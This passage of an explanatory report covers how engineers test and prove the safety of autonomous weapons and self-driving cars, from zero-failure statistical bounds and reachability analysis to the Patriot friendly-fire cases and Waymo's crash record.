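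Testers can measure how good a search is by planting faults in a copy of the weapon's software. Finding no faults in the real version is fairly encouraging if the search found 45 of 50 planted faults, but means little if it found only 10. The planted faults should include some that only a deliberate opponent would trigger, and the people who plant them should not be the ones who built the search.

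## How many tests would show that a dangerous failure is rare?

When an automated search finds no failures, testers still don't know how often the weapon might fail. The obvious way to find out is to run many trials and count the failures. If there are none, simple arithmetic gives an upper limit on the failure rate.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a weapon fails dangerously with probability *p* in every trial, and no trial affects another. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Working at 95 per cent confidence, testers reject any value of *p* that would have given such a clean record less than a 5 per cent chance. The limit comes from

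(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*.

| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

A single successful flight, like the Blaze's in Latvia, is almost no evidence that failures are rare. Thirty flights would be a generous test programme for an expensive missile, but a missile that fails one time in eleven would still pass all thirty about 6 per cent of the time. Running 30,000 trials would take six years at 20 trials a day and 250 working days a year, and the engineers could not change the software during that time. A single failure would raise the number of trials needed to about 47,000.

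### Software and cars

One failure in 10,000 is a modest target by civilian standards. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, cite a requirement that airliners have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. They explain that military systems often have lower safety requirements because protection from the enemy depends largely on sophisticated technology, which conflicts with the simple designs needed to protect against the system's own faults.

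Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated that a system that fails once in a billion ten-hour missions would run for more than a million years, on average, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait for the first failure would still be 114 years.

Engineers normally fix each fault as it appears. Littlewood and Strigini extrapolated from the resulting improvement, using failure data from a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time rose nearly twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. The common faults show up first, and fixing the rare ones that remain takes longer and helps less.

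They also calculated how likely a program is to keep running without failure. If testers start with no knowledge of the program and it runs for *t*₀ hours without failing, the chance that it runs for another *t* hours without failing is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). After 1,000 hours without failure, it has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, but testers can be 95 per cent sure of only the next 53.

The best-known calculation of this kind is about cars. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a study from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, started from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show at 95 per cent confidence that self-driving cars are no deadlier, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. Measuring the death rate to within 20 per cent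 would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years. (A later section covers how such cars have actually performed.)

Road testing is still useful for measuring events more common than deaths. Kalra and Paddock found that a few million miles could be enough to show that injuries or crashes are rare, if none occurred during the test.

### Adding what testers already know

Testers usually know something about a system before they test it. They may have proved that a simple emergency cut-off works, or have built similar systems before. Bayesian methods combine this prior evidence with the test results, but they normally require testers to assign a probability to every possible failure rate, and testers will end up inventing some of these.

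Conservative Bayesian methods ask for less. Testers state only what they can defend, for example that they are 90 per cent confident the failure rate meets some ambitious goal *g*. The method then considers every set of beliefs that fits this statement and uses the least favourable one. To show that the rate is no higher than *p*, the least favourable case puts the 90 per cent exactly at *g* and the other 10 per cent just above *p*. If θ is the prior confidence, then after *n* clean trials the testers' confidence is

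θ(1 − *g*)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − *g*)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) applied this to Kalra and Paddock's problem in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, assuming a goal of making cars 100 times safer than human drivers. Testers who began 90 per cent confident of meeting the goal would need 69 million miles without a death instead of 275 million. Those who began 10 per cent confident would need 476 million.

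For a weapon with a limit of 1 in 10,000 and a goal of 1 in a million, the same formula gives about 7,500 failure-free trials for the confident testers and 52,000 for the doubtful ones. Testers who start at 50 per cent need about 30,000, about the same as the zero-failure bound. Prior evidence can therefore save a lot of testing, but only if it is good. A proof that a cut-off switch works might justify 90 per cent confidence that the drone will stop when told to. It would be much harder to justify the same confidence in how the drone will handle an enemy's decoys, because the evidence for that depends on the threat model.

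The basic method also assumes that trials are independent and that the failure rate stays constant. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) allowed for doubt about independence and found that a record with no failures can sometimes justify less confidence than a record with a few failures. A long run without failures may mean only that the trials were so alike that one success almost guaranteed the next, and scattered failures are evidence against that explanation.

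The records can also mislead. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied data that list failures without distinguishing false alarms from missed dangers, and found that even cautious use of such data could produce dangerously optimistic conclusions. For a weapon, such data would not distinguish firing at a friend from failing to fire at an enemy. Their model assumes independent trials from a stable pattern of use, which they describe as approximate at best.

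### Patriot in 2003

How rare a failure has to be depends on how many opportunities it has to occur. Of the eleven engagements by American Patriot batteries during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, nine were successful against ballistic missiles and two hit friendly aircraft, according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011). Patriot had classified a British Tornado as a radar-seeking missile and a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and three airmen died.

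By this count, 18 per cent of the engagements were against friendly aircraft. But coalition aircraft made 41,000 flights, so Patriot shot down about one aircraft per 20,000. The Defense Science Board (2005) pointed out that the 60 Patriot units in the field could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If they had two million such opportunities, Patriot made one fatal error per million.

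Suppose testers had shown Patriot a friendly aircraft 30,000 times before the war without a mistake. They could have claimed an error rate below 1 in 10,000, but a rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean 200 friendly aircraft shot down in two million observations. To claim a rate below one in a million, they would have needed three million observations without a mistake. Even at one in a million, two shootdowns in two million observations would not be surprising.

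Bad luck only partly explains the shootdowns. The electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft worked very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Patriot's operation was largely automatic, and the Army had trained crews to trust the software. *Machine Failing* (2024) argues that decisions by procurement officials and contractors during software development were central to the accidents. An American pilot also mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it.

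Friendly fire is still a danger. Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, reports that it destroyed three American F-15Es over Kuwait during Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran.

### When the enemy chooses the conditions

Unlike the Tornado and F/A-18 pilots, who were not trying to make Patriot fire at them, an enemy tries to make a weapon fail. The zero-failure bound then loses its main justification, because the trials are no longer a random sample of the conditions the weapon will meet.

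Suppose a drone fails in one of every 10,000 test conditions, perhaps when a bright flash reaches its camera at a particular angle and distance. On the range its average failure rate is 0.01 per cent. The enemy then discovers the flash and manages to create it in a fraction *q* of encounters. The failure rate in war becomes

*q* + (1 − *q*)/10,000

If the enemy produces the flash in 1 per cent of encounters, the drone fails about 100 times as often as it did in testing. If the enemy produces it in half of all encounters, the drone fails in about half of them. Engineers could cut the failure rate in testing a hundredfold by narrowing the weakness to one test condition in a million, but the drone would fail about as often against an enemy that could still produce the flash at the same rate.

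A rarer weakness is harder to find by luck, and this one would take an enemy 10,000 encounters on average. Rarity is much less of an obstacle to an enemy with a captured copy and a good search program, as the attacks on the Go program KataGo showed. Importance sampling does not remove the problem, because its weights depend on how often testers expect each condition to occur.

Zhao and colleagues show how much a change in conditions can weaken the evidence from earlier tests. In their example, a car with 69 million clean miles in one city moves to another. Its testers began with 90 per cent confidence that it had met the safety goal in the first city. If they are also 80 per cent sure that the car will be at least as safe in the second, they need about 170 million more clean miles there. If they are no more than 10 per cent sure, the method gives a worst-case confidence of zero, however many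 miles the car drives in either city.

For a weapon, the test range corresponds to the first city and the war to the second. Few testers could justifiably be even 10 per cent sure that a weapon will fail no more often against an enemy who is looking for its weaknesses than it did on the range. The rest would need other evidence about its failure rate in war before trials without failures could count as evidence in this method.

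### A fleet with the same flaw

The bound also depends on failures being independent, which is a poor assumption for identical copies of a program. Suppose an army launches 1,000 drones a day, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a dangerous failure. On average, one drone fails every ten days. If the failures are independent, the army will practically never see ten on the same day. If they all have the same cause and it affects every drone at once, all 1,000 will fail together on an average of one day in 10,000, and none will fail on the other days.

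The average is the same in both cases. Scharre calls the extreme outcome "mass fratricide", in which large numbers of weapons turn on their own side. He includes manipulation by the enemy among the possible causes, and an enemy who can trigger the failure can also choose when it happens.

Shared flaws also make testing less informative. Flying 1,000 identical drones together on each of 30 days produces 30,000 results, but these are equivalent to far fewer independent trials. A standard correction for grouped trials divides the total by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of drones in each group and *r* is the correlation between their results. The 30,000 results are equivalent to about 2,700 independent trials if the correlation is 0.01, and to 30 if it is perfect.

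An army could give its drones different software so that they don't all fail together, but it would struggle to show that this had worked. Butler and Finelli consider programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, two would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often, testers could run them for a century and would most likely never see a joint failure.

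### What counting can still establish

Statistical testing is good at finding common faults. If testers had launched ten Sparrow missiles under the conditions in which a quarter of Sparrows misfired over Vietnam, they would have had a 94 per cent chance of seeing at least one misfire.

Testers can get more from a limited number of trials by dividing them among countermeasures. If they ran 600 trials across a mixture of conditions without a failure, they could claim an average failure rate below 0.5 per cent. If they instead ran 30 trials against each of 20 countermeasures, again without a failure, they could claim a rate below 9.5 per cent against each one. The second claim is more useful, even though its limit is much higher, because an enemy will look for the countermeasure that works best and keep using it rather than spread its efforts evenly over the 20.

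Counting failures works best when the people at risk are not trying to make the weapon fail, as with friendly pilots and civilians. After 2003 the Army gave Patriot a mode called Weapon Safe, in which it can't fire unless an operator agrees. A battery with its launchers disabled could track ordinary air traffic for months and record every aircraft it would have attacked. Testers could collect millions of observations. They would still need separate trials for damaged friendly aircraft returning with broken identification systems, and for enemies who imitate a friendly signal.

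## Can a mathematical proof cover an opponent nobody has seen?

Tests, searches and statistics are all limited by testers not knowing what the enemy's software will do. A proof can sometimes work without that knowledge. If engineers know a rival drone's top speed, they can calculate the earliest moment it could arrive, whatever software is steering it. Even if the enemy rewrites that software, the engine and airframe still limit how fast the drone can fly.

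Worst-case methods of this kind need limits on what an opponent can do, but not a copy of its algorithm. Those limits are usually the part of the threat model that analysts know best.

### A 300-metre warning line

Suppose a hovering patrol drone must consult its operator about any approaching aircraft, and the operator needs four seconds to answer before the aircraft comes within 100 metres. Engineers assume that a rival drone flies at 50 metres per second at most. It can cover 200 metres in four seconds, so the patrol drone has to call its operator when the rival is still

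100 + 4 × 50 = 300 metres away.

The engineers do not need a list of the rival's tactics, because the calculation already allows for the quickest way in, a straight dash at full speed. If the rival swerves, feints or stops, it will take longer to arrive.

Suppose the rival has a better engine than anyone thought and flies at 90 metres per second. It covers the 200 metres in 2.2 seconds and arrives before the operator has answered. The proof's logic was correct, but it assumed a lower top speed. At 90 metres per second, the warning line should have been at 460 metres. Wind could cause a smaller error of the same kind. A drone that flies at 50 metres per second in still air covers the ground at 65 with a tailwind of 15, which leaves the operator about 3.1 seconds.

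### Assume-guarantee contracts

An assume-guarantee contract is a statement that a system will satisfy a property as long as its surroundings satisfy stated assumptions. *Pacti* (Incer, Badithela and colleagues, 2023) defines it with sets. Suppose every conceivable encounter has a complete record. Let A be the set of records that the patrol drone's policy allows, and B the set that the rival's policy allows. When the two drones meet, the record of their encounter must be in both sets, written A ∩ B.

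The contract is a pair (D, G). D contains every record that fits the assumptions, and G every record that fits the guarantee. The patrol drone satisfies the contract if

A ∩ B ⊆ G for every B ⊆ D,

where ⊆ means "lies entirely within". In the example, D contains the encounters in which the rival never exceeds 50 metres per second, and G those in which the operator gets four seconds. The largest B that the assumptions allow is D itself, so engineers only have to check that A ∩ D ⊆ G. They need to be confident that the rival's behaviour lies within D, but they do not need its code. If the rival's behaviour goes outside D, the contract promises nothing.

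One contract is stricter than another if it assumes less or guarantees more. A drone that gives its operator four seconds against rivals flying at up to 90 metres per second also does so against rivals flying at 50, so engineers can reuse the proof when the enemy fields something slower. (A later section asks what happens when two such contracts meet.)

### The pursuit game

Multiplication was enough for the warning line because the patrol drone stayed still. When both aircraft can turn and accelerate, engineers can use reachability analysis, which finds every starting position from which an opponent could force a disaster. In *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017) describe it as a game in which Player 1 steers one's own aircraft to maximise the distance between the two, while Player 2 steers the rival to minimise it.

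The state *x* lists the positions, speeds and headings of both aircraft. It changes at a rate *f*(*x*, *a*, *b*), where *a* is Player 1's current action and *b* is Player 2's, and each player can choose only actions that are physically possible. Let *l*(*x*) be the distance between the aircraft minus 100 metres, so that it is negative when the rival is too close. The clock starts at a negative time *t* and ends at 0. The value *V*(*t*, *x*) is the margin *l* at the end if both players play perfectly from state *x*. It satisfies the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation:

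∂*V*/∂*t* + max over *a* of min over *b* of [∇*V* · *f*(*x*, *a*, *b*)] = 0, with *V*(0, *x*) = *l*(*x*)

The term ∂*V*/∂*t* is the rate at which the value changes over time when the state is held fixed. The gradient ∇*V* gives the change in value for a small change in each part of the state. Multiplying it by *f* gives the rate at which the players' actions change the value. Player 1 picks *a* to make that rate as high as possible, knowing that Player 2 will pick *b* to make it as low as possible. A computer starts from the known values at time 0 and works backwards.

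Player 1 can stay safe if it starts in any state where *V*(*t*, *x*) is above zero, and the solution also gives the actions that keep it safe.

The warning line is easy to check. If *r* is the distance to the rival, the solution is *V* = *r* − 100 + 50*t*. Four seconds before the end, *t* is −4 and *V* is *r* − 300, which is positive only beyond 300 metres. In the equation, ∂*V*/∂*t* is 50 and the rival's best action contributes −50, so they sum to zero. If the patrol drone could immediately retreat at 20 metres per second, the players' term would be 20 − 50 = −30, and the line would move in to 220 metres.

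This proof covers only four seconds. In open sky, a faster rival will eventually catch a slower drone, so the proof can only guarantee the operator some time before that happens.

The equation also considers only the distance at the end. A rival that cannot hover might fly through the 100-metre circle and be out again by then. To cover the whole period, engineers use a slightly different equation, which *Recurrent Control Barrier Functions* (2025) gives for a system without an opponent. If H stands for the term with the maximum and minimum, it becomes

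min{∂*V*/∂*t* + H, *l*(*x*) − *V*} = 0.

The second part caps *V* at the current margin, so a drone that is already too close does not count as safe even if it escapes later.

Player 2 has an advantage in this game because it sees what Player 1 is doing at every instant and can respond without delay. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) notes that this makes the result conservative. Real enemies react more slowly. It also means that no enemy algorithm can defeat Player 1 from a safe state as long as the enemy stays within the assumed physical limits. The attacks on KataGo established only a minimum for how exploitable it was, whereas reachability analysis gives the worst case over every possible B, although only for the physics in the model.

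### Letting a simple controller take over

Runtime assurance lets engineers use a learned policy they cannot verify to fly the mission, as long as a simpler, verified controller can still rescue the aircraft. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes a common design in which a monitor switches between a high-performance controller that nobody has to trust and a simple safe one. Military jets already have a similar system for avoiding the ground, which rolls the wings level and pulls up when it predicts a crash.

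Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a smoother version on the X-62A, the modified F-16 that also flew the AI dogfights. Their software, Guardrails, keeps calculating what would happen if the aircraft began a level 180-degree turn at that moment. Let *m* be the smallest safety margin during that manoeuvre. As long as *m* is not negative, the aircraft receives the command

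(1 − λ) × the pilot's command + λ × the turn command, where λ = e^(−β*m*).

λ rises from close to 0 far from any limit, where the pilot flies normally, to 1 at the limit, where the software has full control. The constant β sets how sharply control passes from the pilot to the software. Predicting one manoeuvre takes far less computing than solving the pursuit game for all eight variables in the team's model of the aircraft.

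Over five flights in September 2024, a test pilot tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. The pilot flew towards a ceiling of 22,700 feet and a floor of 18,700, and the aircraft stayed between them. When the pilot rolled towards forbidden airspace, the software held the aircraft parallel to the boundary. In one trial, the pilot made repeated attempts over ten minutes.

Guardrails completed all 14 planned tests, though the g-force briefly exceeded its limit by a fraction of a g. The team had used a simplified model of how the aircraft responds to commands, and the real response was more complicated. Guardrails also intervened rather far above the altitude floor, and the aircraft bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against it.

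These results are impressive for a real fighter, but the adversary was the aircraft's own pilot, whose commands the software could overrule. The software could not overrule an enemy in another aircraft, and the team leaves avoiding other aircraft to future work.

*Context-Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (2026) describes a similar trial on the ground, in which a professional driver tried to steer a full-size car out of a marked corridor. The software kept the car inside, often by reversing the steering near the edge. It did so even when the researchers gave it a somewhat wrong value for the tyres' grip. In simulation, larger errors in either direction led to failures.

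The Air Force has continued this work with autonomous agents. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes flights in April 2026 that tested an outside supplier's agent and safety rules meant to keep autonomous vehicles within limits set by their users. It gives no figures for how well the rules worked.

### Proofs about neural networks

Engineers can also try to prove properties of the learned controller itself. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, still call this an open problem. Each competition task gives a program a network, a range of inputs, a property that the output must have, and a time limit. The program has to prove that the property holds for every input in the range or find an input that breaks it. A correct answer earns 10 points, running out of time earns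 nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. The heavy penalty makes sense because engineers who trust a false proof may stop looking for the fault.

A basic method passes the whole range of inputs through the network, one layer at a time. Suppose part of a network subtracts one number from another, and each lies between 0 and 1. The result must lie between −1 and 1. If the two numbers are always equal, the result is always 0, but a program that tracks only the ranges will still calculate −1 to 1. It can split the range in half and treat each half separately, which narrows the answer to between −0.5 and 0.5. More splits narrow it further, but in a large network the number of cases can grow very quickly. The winning program, α,β-CROWN, uses tighter bounds than these and still has to split difficult problems.

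For a drone that recognises tanks, such a program might prove that the network gives the right answer for one photograph even if every pixel gets up to 2 per cent brighter or darker. The proof would cover far more pictures than anyone could test, and an enemy could not find an exception among them. But a metal cage over the turret changes many pixels by much more than 2 per cent. Nobody can define the set of all possible pictures of tanks, so the program cannot check them all.

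Networks that take a few physical measurements, such as distance, speed and bearing, are better candidates for proof. The competition's tasks include such networks, built for a drone version of the collision-avoidance system ACAS X. For realistic systems with learned parts, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) considers complete verification out of reach for now and runtime assurance a practical complement.

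### When the assumptions fail

A proof can assume a wrong limit on an opponent's behaviour as well as on its speed. *LEAP-CBF* (Yu and Fan, 2026) describes a trial in which a four-legged robot walked between waypoints while avoiding a small drone. The robot's safety software had learned from simulations in which the drone flew straight at a constant speed, but the real drone kept turning towards the robot at random. The robot collided with the drone when it used software based on standard reachability analysis, and did better with a version that allowed for limited disturbances. Because a real opponent can change direction, it would have been safer to assume a maximum turning rate than straight flight.

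A proof's guarantee can also fail if sensor readings are false. If jamming makes a rival appear 50 metres farther away than it is, the patrol drone will call its operator when the true distance is 250 metres, and the operator will have three seconds instead of four. *Secure Safety Filter* (2025) reports flights in which researchers fed false readings to a real quadcopter. In two of the attacks, an ordinary safety filter failed to keep it out of the forbidden area, while a hardened filter brought it back to safety. The quadcopter had two flight controllers with separate sensors. Separate sensors help less if one attack affects both controllers, as false satellite signals might.

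*GUARDIAN* (2026) instead builds measurement uncertainty into the safety calculation. For the patrol drone, engineers would move the line out by 50 metres if they knew that no deception could add more than that to the measured distance. A limit on deception is harder to justify than a limit on speed, because it depends on the enemy's ingenuity as well as its equipment. If the radar first detects a rival at 200 metres, there are only two seconds' warning, wherever the line is.

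The computation needed also grows quickly with the number of variables. The standard method divides each variable into steps and calculates *V* at every combination. With 100 steps per variable, a simple game between two aircraft at fixed speeds and the same height has three variables and a million combinations. Eight variables, as in the Guardrails model, would give 10¹⁶. Bansal and colleagues describe ways to split some larger problems into smaller ones without losing accuracy. Neural networks can approximate *V* for others, and *ConDR* (2026) does this for a quadcopter with 13 variables. But the researchers in that study had exact solutions to compare with only for the games with three and six variables, and an unverified approximation is not a proof.

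The problem is harder with several opponents. Bansal and colleagues call the joint game between two teams intractable, but they describe a way to get a partial answer by analyzing one attacker and one interceptor at a time. Suppose five drones attack a base that has three interceptors. Engineers work out which attackers each interceptor is certain to catch. If they can assign each interceptor a different attacker that it is certain to catch, at most two attackers will get through. This guarantee is useful provided that the interceptors do not get in one another's way, as the three aircraft in the ACAS X simulations did.

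### Too cautious to be useful

Engineers can protect a proof against wrong limits by assuming a stronger enemy. If they allow for a jet at 300 metres per second, the patrol drone's warning line moves out to 1,300 metres. The area inside it becomes almost 19 times as large, and near an airport the operator would answer calls all day.

The same problem appeared in a simulation by So and colleagues, in which a robot had to get past a crowd of five faster-moving agents. The robot was not safe enough when its software assumed only small disturbances, and it made too little progress when the software assumed large ones.

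Their alternative is to limit the opponent's total effort over time, which allows brief bursts of any strength. The software then estimates the least effort that would cause a collision, much like searching for the enemy's easiest successful attack. This gave a better balance between safety and progress in their trials. The guarantee applies to the exact calculation, but their neural network only approximates it.

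An enemy can also exploit a cautious rule. If the patrol drone always retreats when something crosses its warning line, a cheap drone can push it away from the base it is guarding. The safety proof would still hold, because the two drones would never collide. Engineers would need a second proof to show that the patrol drone can also guard the base, and they might find that no policy meets both requirements.

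### What a proof can be about

Reachability analysis requires engineers to describe an unsafe set as a function of the state, such as *l*(*x*). This works well for distance, speed, area and time, but not for many of the things people most want from a weapon.

| Requirement | Can engineers state it physically? | What a proof would still assume |
|---|---|---|
| Stay 100 metres from other aircraft | Yes | Limits on their movement; accurate sensors |
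| Fire only inside a set area | Yes | A correct position |
| Fire only at military vehicles | Only in part | That the weapon recognises them correctly |
| Do not provoke escalation | No | How people on the other side will react |

The limits on time and area in the US directive belong with the first two requirements, so they are good candidates for proof.

Whether an action provokes escalation depends on what foreign officers believe about it, and *x* does not include their beliefs. Engineers can replace the requirement to avoid escalation with physical rules that seem likely to help, such as staying 20 kilometres from a border or never firing first. They may be able to prove that the drone obeys those rules, but the proof does not show that the rules prevent a war. The two patrol drones described earlier could still start a battle even if each had such a proof.

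## How do carmakers and stock exchanges deal with machines they do not control?

The patrol drone's warning line allowed for anything a rival's engine could do, but carmakers can't be that strict. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) consider a car on a busy highway with other cars on every side. One of them could swerve into it whatever it does, so a car that had to be safe against every possible move could never go on the road.

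The three researchers, from the driving-technology company Mobileye, therefore require only that the car never cause an accident and that it leave room for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into formulas.

### A safe following distance

The simplest formula gives the gap that a car should keep behind the car in front:

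*d* = *v*ᵣ*ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v*ᵣ + *aρ*)²/(2*b*) − *v*_f²/(2*B*)

Here *v*ᵣ and *v*_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and *ρ* is the rear car's response time. The rear car may accelerate at up to *a* before it responds, and then brakes at *b* or harder. *B* is the hardest braking its makers expect from the front car. (If the answer is negative, the safe distance is zero.)

Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second, or 72 kilometres an hour. The response time is half a second, *a* is 2 metres per second squared, *b* is 4 and *B* is 8. Then

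*d* = 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 metres.

The value of *B* is an assumption about somebody else's car, and a car with good brakes and tyres can exceed it. If the front car brakes at 10, it stops five metres sooner, and a rear car that brakes at 4 will hit it at about 6 metres per second. Engineers could remove the risk by treating every car ahead as stationary, but the gap would grow to 65 metres and traffic would stop flowing normally. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set such values, because the values determine what one driver may expect of another.

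The formula is an assume-guarantee contract whose limits come from convention as well as physics. If all drivers keep to the assumptions and respond as the rules require, nobody runs into the car in front. This suits road users because nearly all of them want to avoid a crash. An enemy who learned that a convoy of robot trucks assumed a *B* of 8 would send a vehicle that brakes at 10 to cause a collision.

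Drivers who follow the rules can still be unsafe when the road changes. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) notes that a safe following distance on dry, flat pavement is very different from one on an icy hill. If ice cuts the rear car's braking to 2 m/s² while the front car is already on dry road, the safe distance given by the formula rises from 40 metres to 96. A car that kept the icy-road distance everywhere would be too cautious for most people to want to use. The paper instead suggests dividing driving conditions into small regions and proving safety for each.

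### "Reasonably foreseeable" behaviour

IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022 by the engineering association IEEE, lists the minimum set of assumptions about other road users that developers must consider in given scenarios. IEEE's slide deck *Overview of P2846* (2022) illustrates such assumptions with the question of whether a driver would expect a pedestrian near the road to jump sideways into it at any moment, or would rely on experience of what people usually do.

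A companion document from IEEE (2024) covers how to choose values for the assumptions and check them against a safety model's output. IEEE warns that following this advice does not guarantee the safety of the whole system.

Regulators use the same idea. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for cars that do all the driving themselves, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes two texts with a shared technical basis. One binds the countries that apply it, such as Japan and members of the European Union. The other is a template that countries including the United States and China can choose to turn into national law.

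The binding text, Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. UN News expected it to take effect in about a month, but a treaty notice from the United Nations (2026) gave countries six months from 30 July to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, it will take effect around the end of January 2027 at the earliest. Guidance on applying both texts went to the forum's November session, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

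Both texts require a manufacturer to present a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, that its system drives at least as safely as a competent and careful human. Neither prescribes a fixed set of tests, but authorities audit the manufacturer's scenarios to see whether they cover reasonably foreseeable conditions. Once the cars are on the road, the manufacturer must monitor them and report significant safety events.

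"Reasonably foreseeable" serves much the same purpose as the Pentagon's "realistic and practicable countermeasures". Both phrases narrow an endless list of possibilities, and the result depends on who draws up the shorter list. A car regulator who doubts a manufacturer's list can compare it with crash reports and recordings of ordinary traffic, but an official reviewing a list of enemy countermeasures has far less to compare it with.

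### Road users learned from driving logs

Recordings of traffic also supply the other road users in simulators. The simplest method replays the recordings exactly, but a replayed driver can't react. If the car under test brakes earlier than the recorded car did, the replayed driver behind may drive through it. Developers therefore train models on the recordings to produce simulated drivers, cyclists and pedestrians that respond to what happens around them.

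The best-known test of their realism is the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, which Montali and colleagues described in 2023. A model receives about a second of real traffic and generates 32 different versions of the next eight seconds. The test then uses those versions to estimate how likely the real road users' behavior was under the model. It looks at road users' speeds and accelerations, their distances from one another and from the edge of the road, and how often they collide or leave the road.

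Suppose a real driver slowed to between 8 and 9 metres per second at some moment. If 8 of the 32 simulated drivers did the same, the model gave that outcome a probability of about 0.25. A model that produces 32 copies of the most common response scores badly whenever the real driver did something else, so the test rewards a realistic range of behaviour.

A high score shows that the simulated people behave like the recorded ones, but it is weaker evidence of how people would react to a car that drives differently from those in the recordings. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues imagine a simulator that estimates the accident rate of one driving policy almost perfectly. Its developers then change the policy, and about once in 100 million opportunities the new version does something odd that confuses human drivers and causes a crash. The simulator may not reproduce this confusion, because nobody in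 the recordings had met the manoeuvre. The researchers conclude that validating the simulator is as hard as validating the car.

Carmakers face the same problem of B depending on A, but in a milder form. Other drivers may misunderstand a new self-driving car, but they don't study it for weaknesses. Developers can also put a few cars on the road, record how people respond and retrain the simulated drivers.

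### The crash record of driverless taxis

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, drove 74,000 miles without a human driver in Phoenix in 2020. In 2024 it drove 20.9 million there, and by then it also operated in other cities. It has now driven enough miles for useful comparisons with human drivers, but comparing deaths takes far more miles than comparing other crashes because deaths are so rare.

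The best independent study is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Until June 2025, companies had to report even tiny bumps involving their automated cars, while people often don't report real crashes. The researchers therefore read each report and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. By that standard, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million. Both figures exclude freeways. Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 60 to 75 per cent.

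Waymo's advantage varied by city. Its crash rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin the rate was slightly higher, but Waymo had only two crashes there.

There is still too little evidence about some kinds of crash. Human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes in 222 billion miles, so we would expect about one in 50 million miles. Waymo had none in the study, but we can learn almost nothing from that about how its fatal crash rate compares with theirs. Three of Waymo's crashes involved cyclists, and the interval for the comparison with human drivers runs from 62 per cent fewer such crashes to nearly four times as many.

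Waymo's own figures cover 271.3 million miles up to June 2026. The company reports 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95 per cent fewer with serious injuries or deaths. The second figure implies about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Because so small a count could be partly due to chance, the true reduction could be between about 85 and 99 per cent, assuming the human rate is exact.

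The choice of which human drivers to compare against matters at least as much as chance. In San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the insurance researchers Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and dangerous, and adds an estimate of unreported crashes. The insurance researchers used police reports from the whole urban area. Waymo's cars do better than human drivers on both measures, by 90 per cent on Waymo's and about 76 per cent on the researchers'.

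Both comparisons include drunk and distracted human drivers, so they don't show that Waymo is safer than a careful driver. Nearly half the Waymo cars in the study's 64 crashes were empty, which left fewer people to injure. Still, two different methods show that these cars crash much less often than the average driver in the places where they operate. The result can't be extended to other companies. Cruise, a former rival, had 41 comparable driverless crashes in the study, but its crash rate can't be calculated because it did not publish enough about its mileage. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) quotes the institute's president as saying that the present reporting system can't support continuous monitoring of a large expansion.

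### When automated cars meet

Most of this driving took place among humans, so it offers little evidence about encounters between robots. Teoh and colleagues mention two minor sideswipes between Cruise cars in the spring of 2023.

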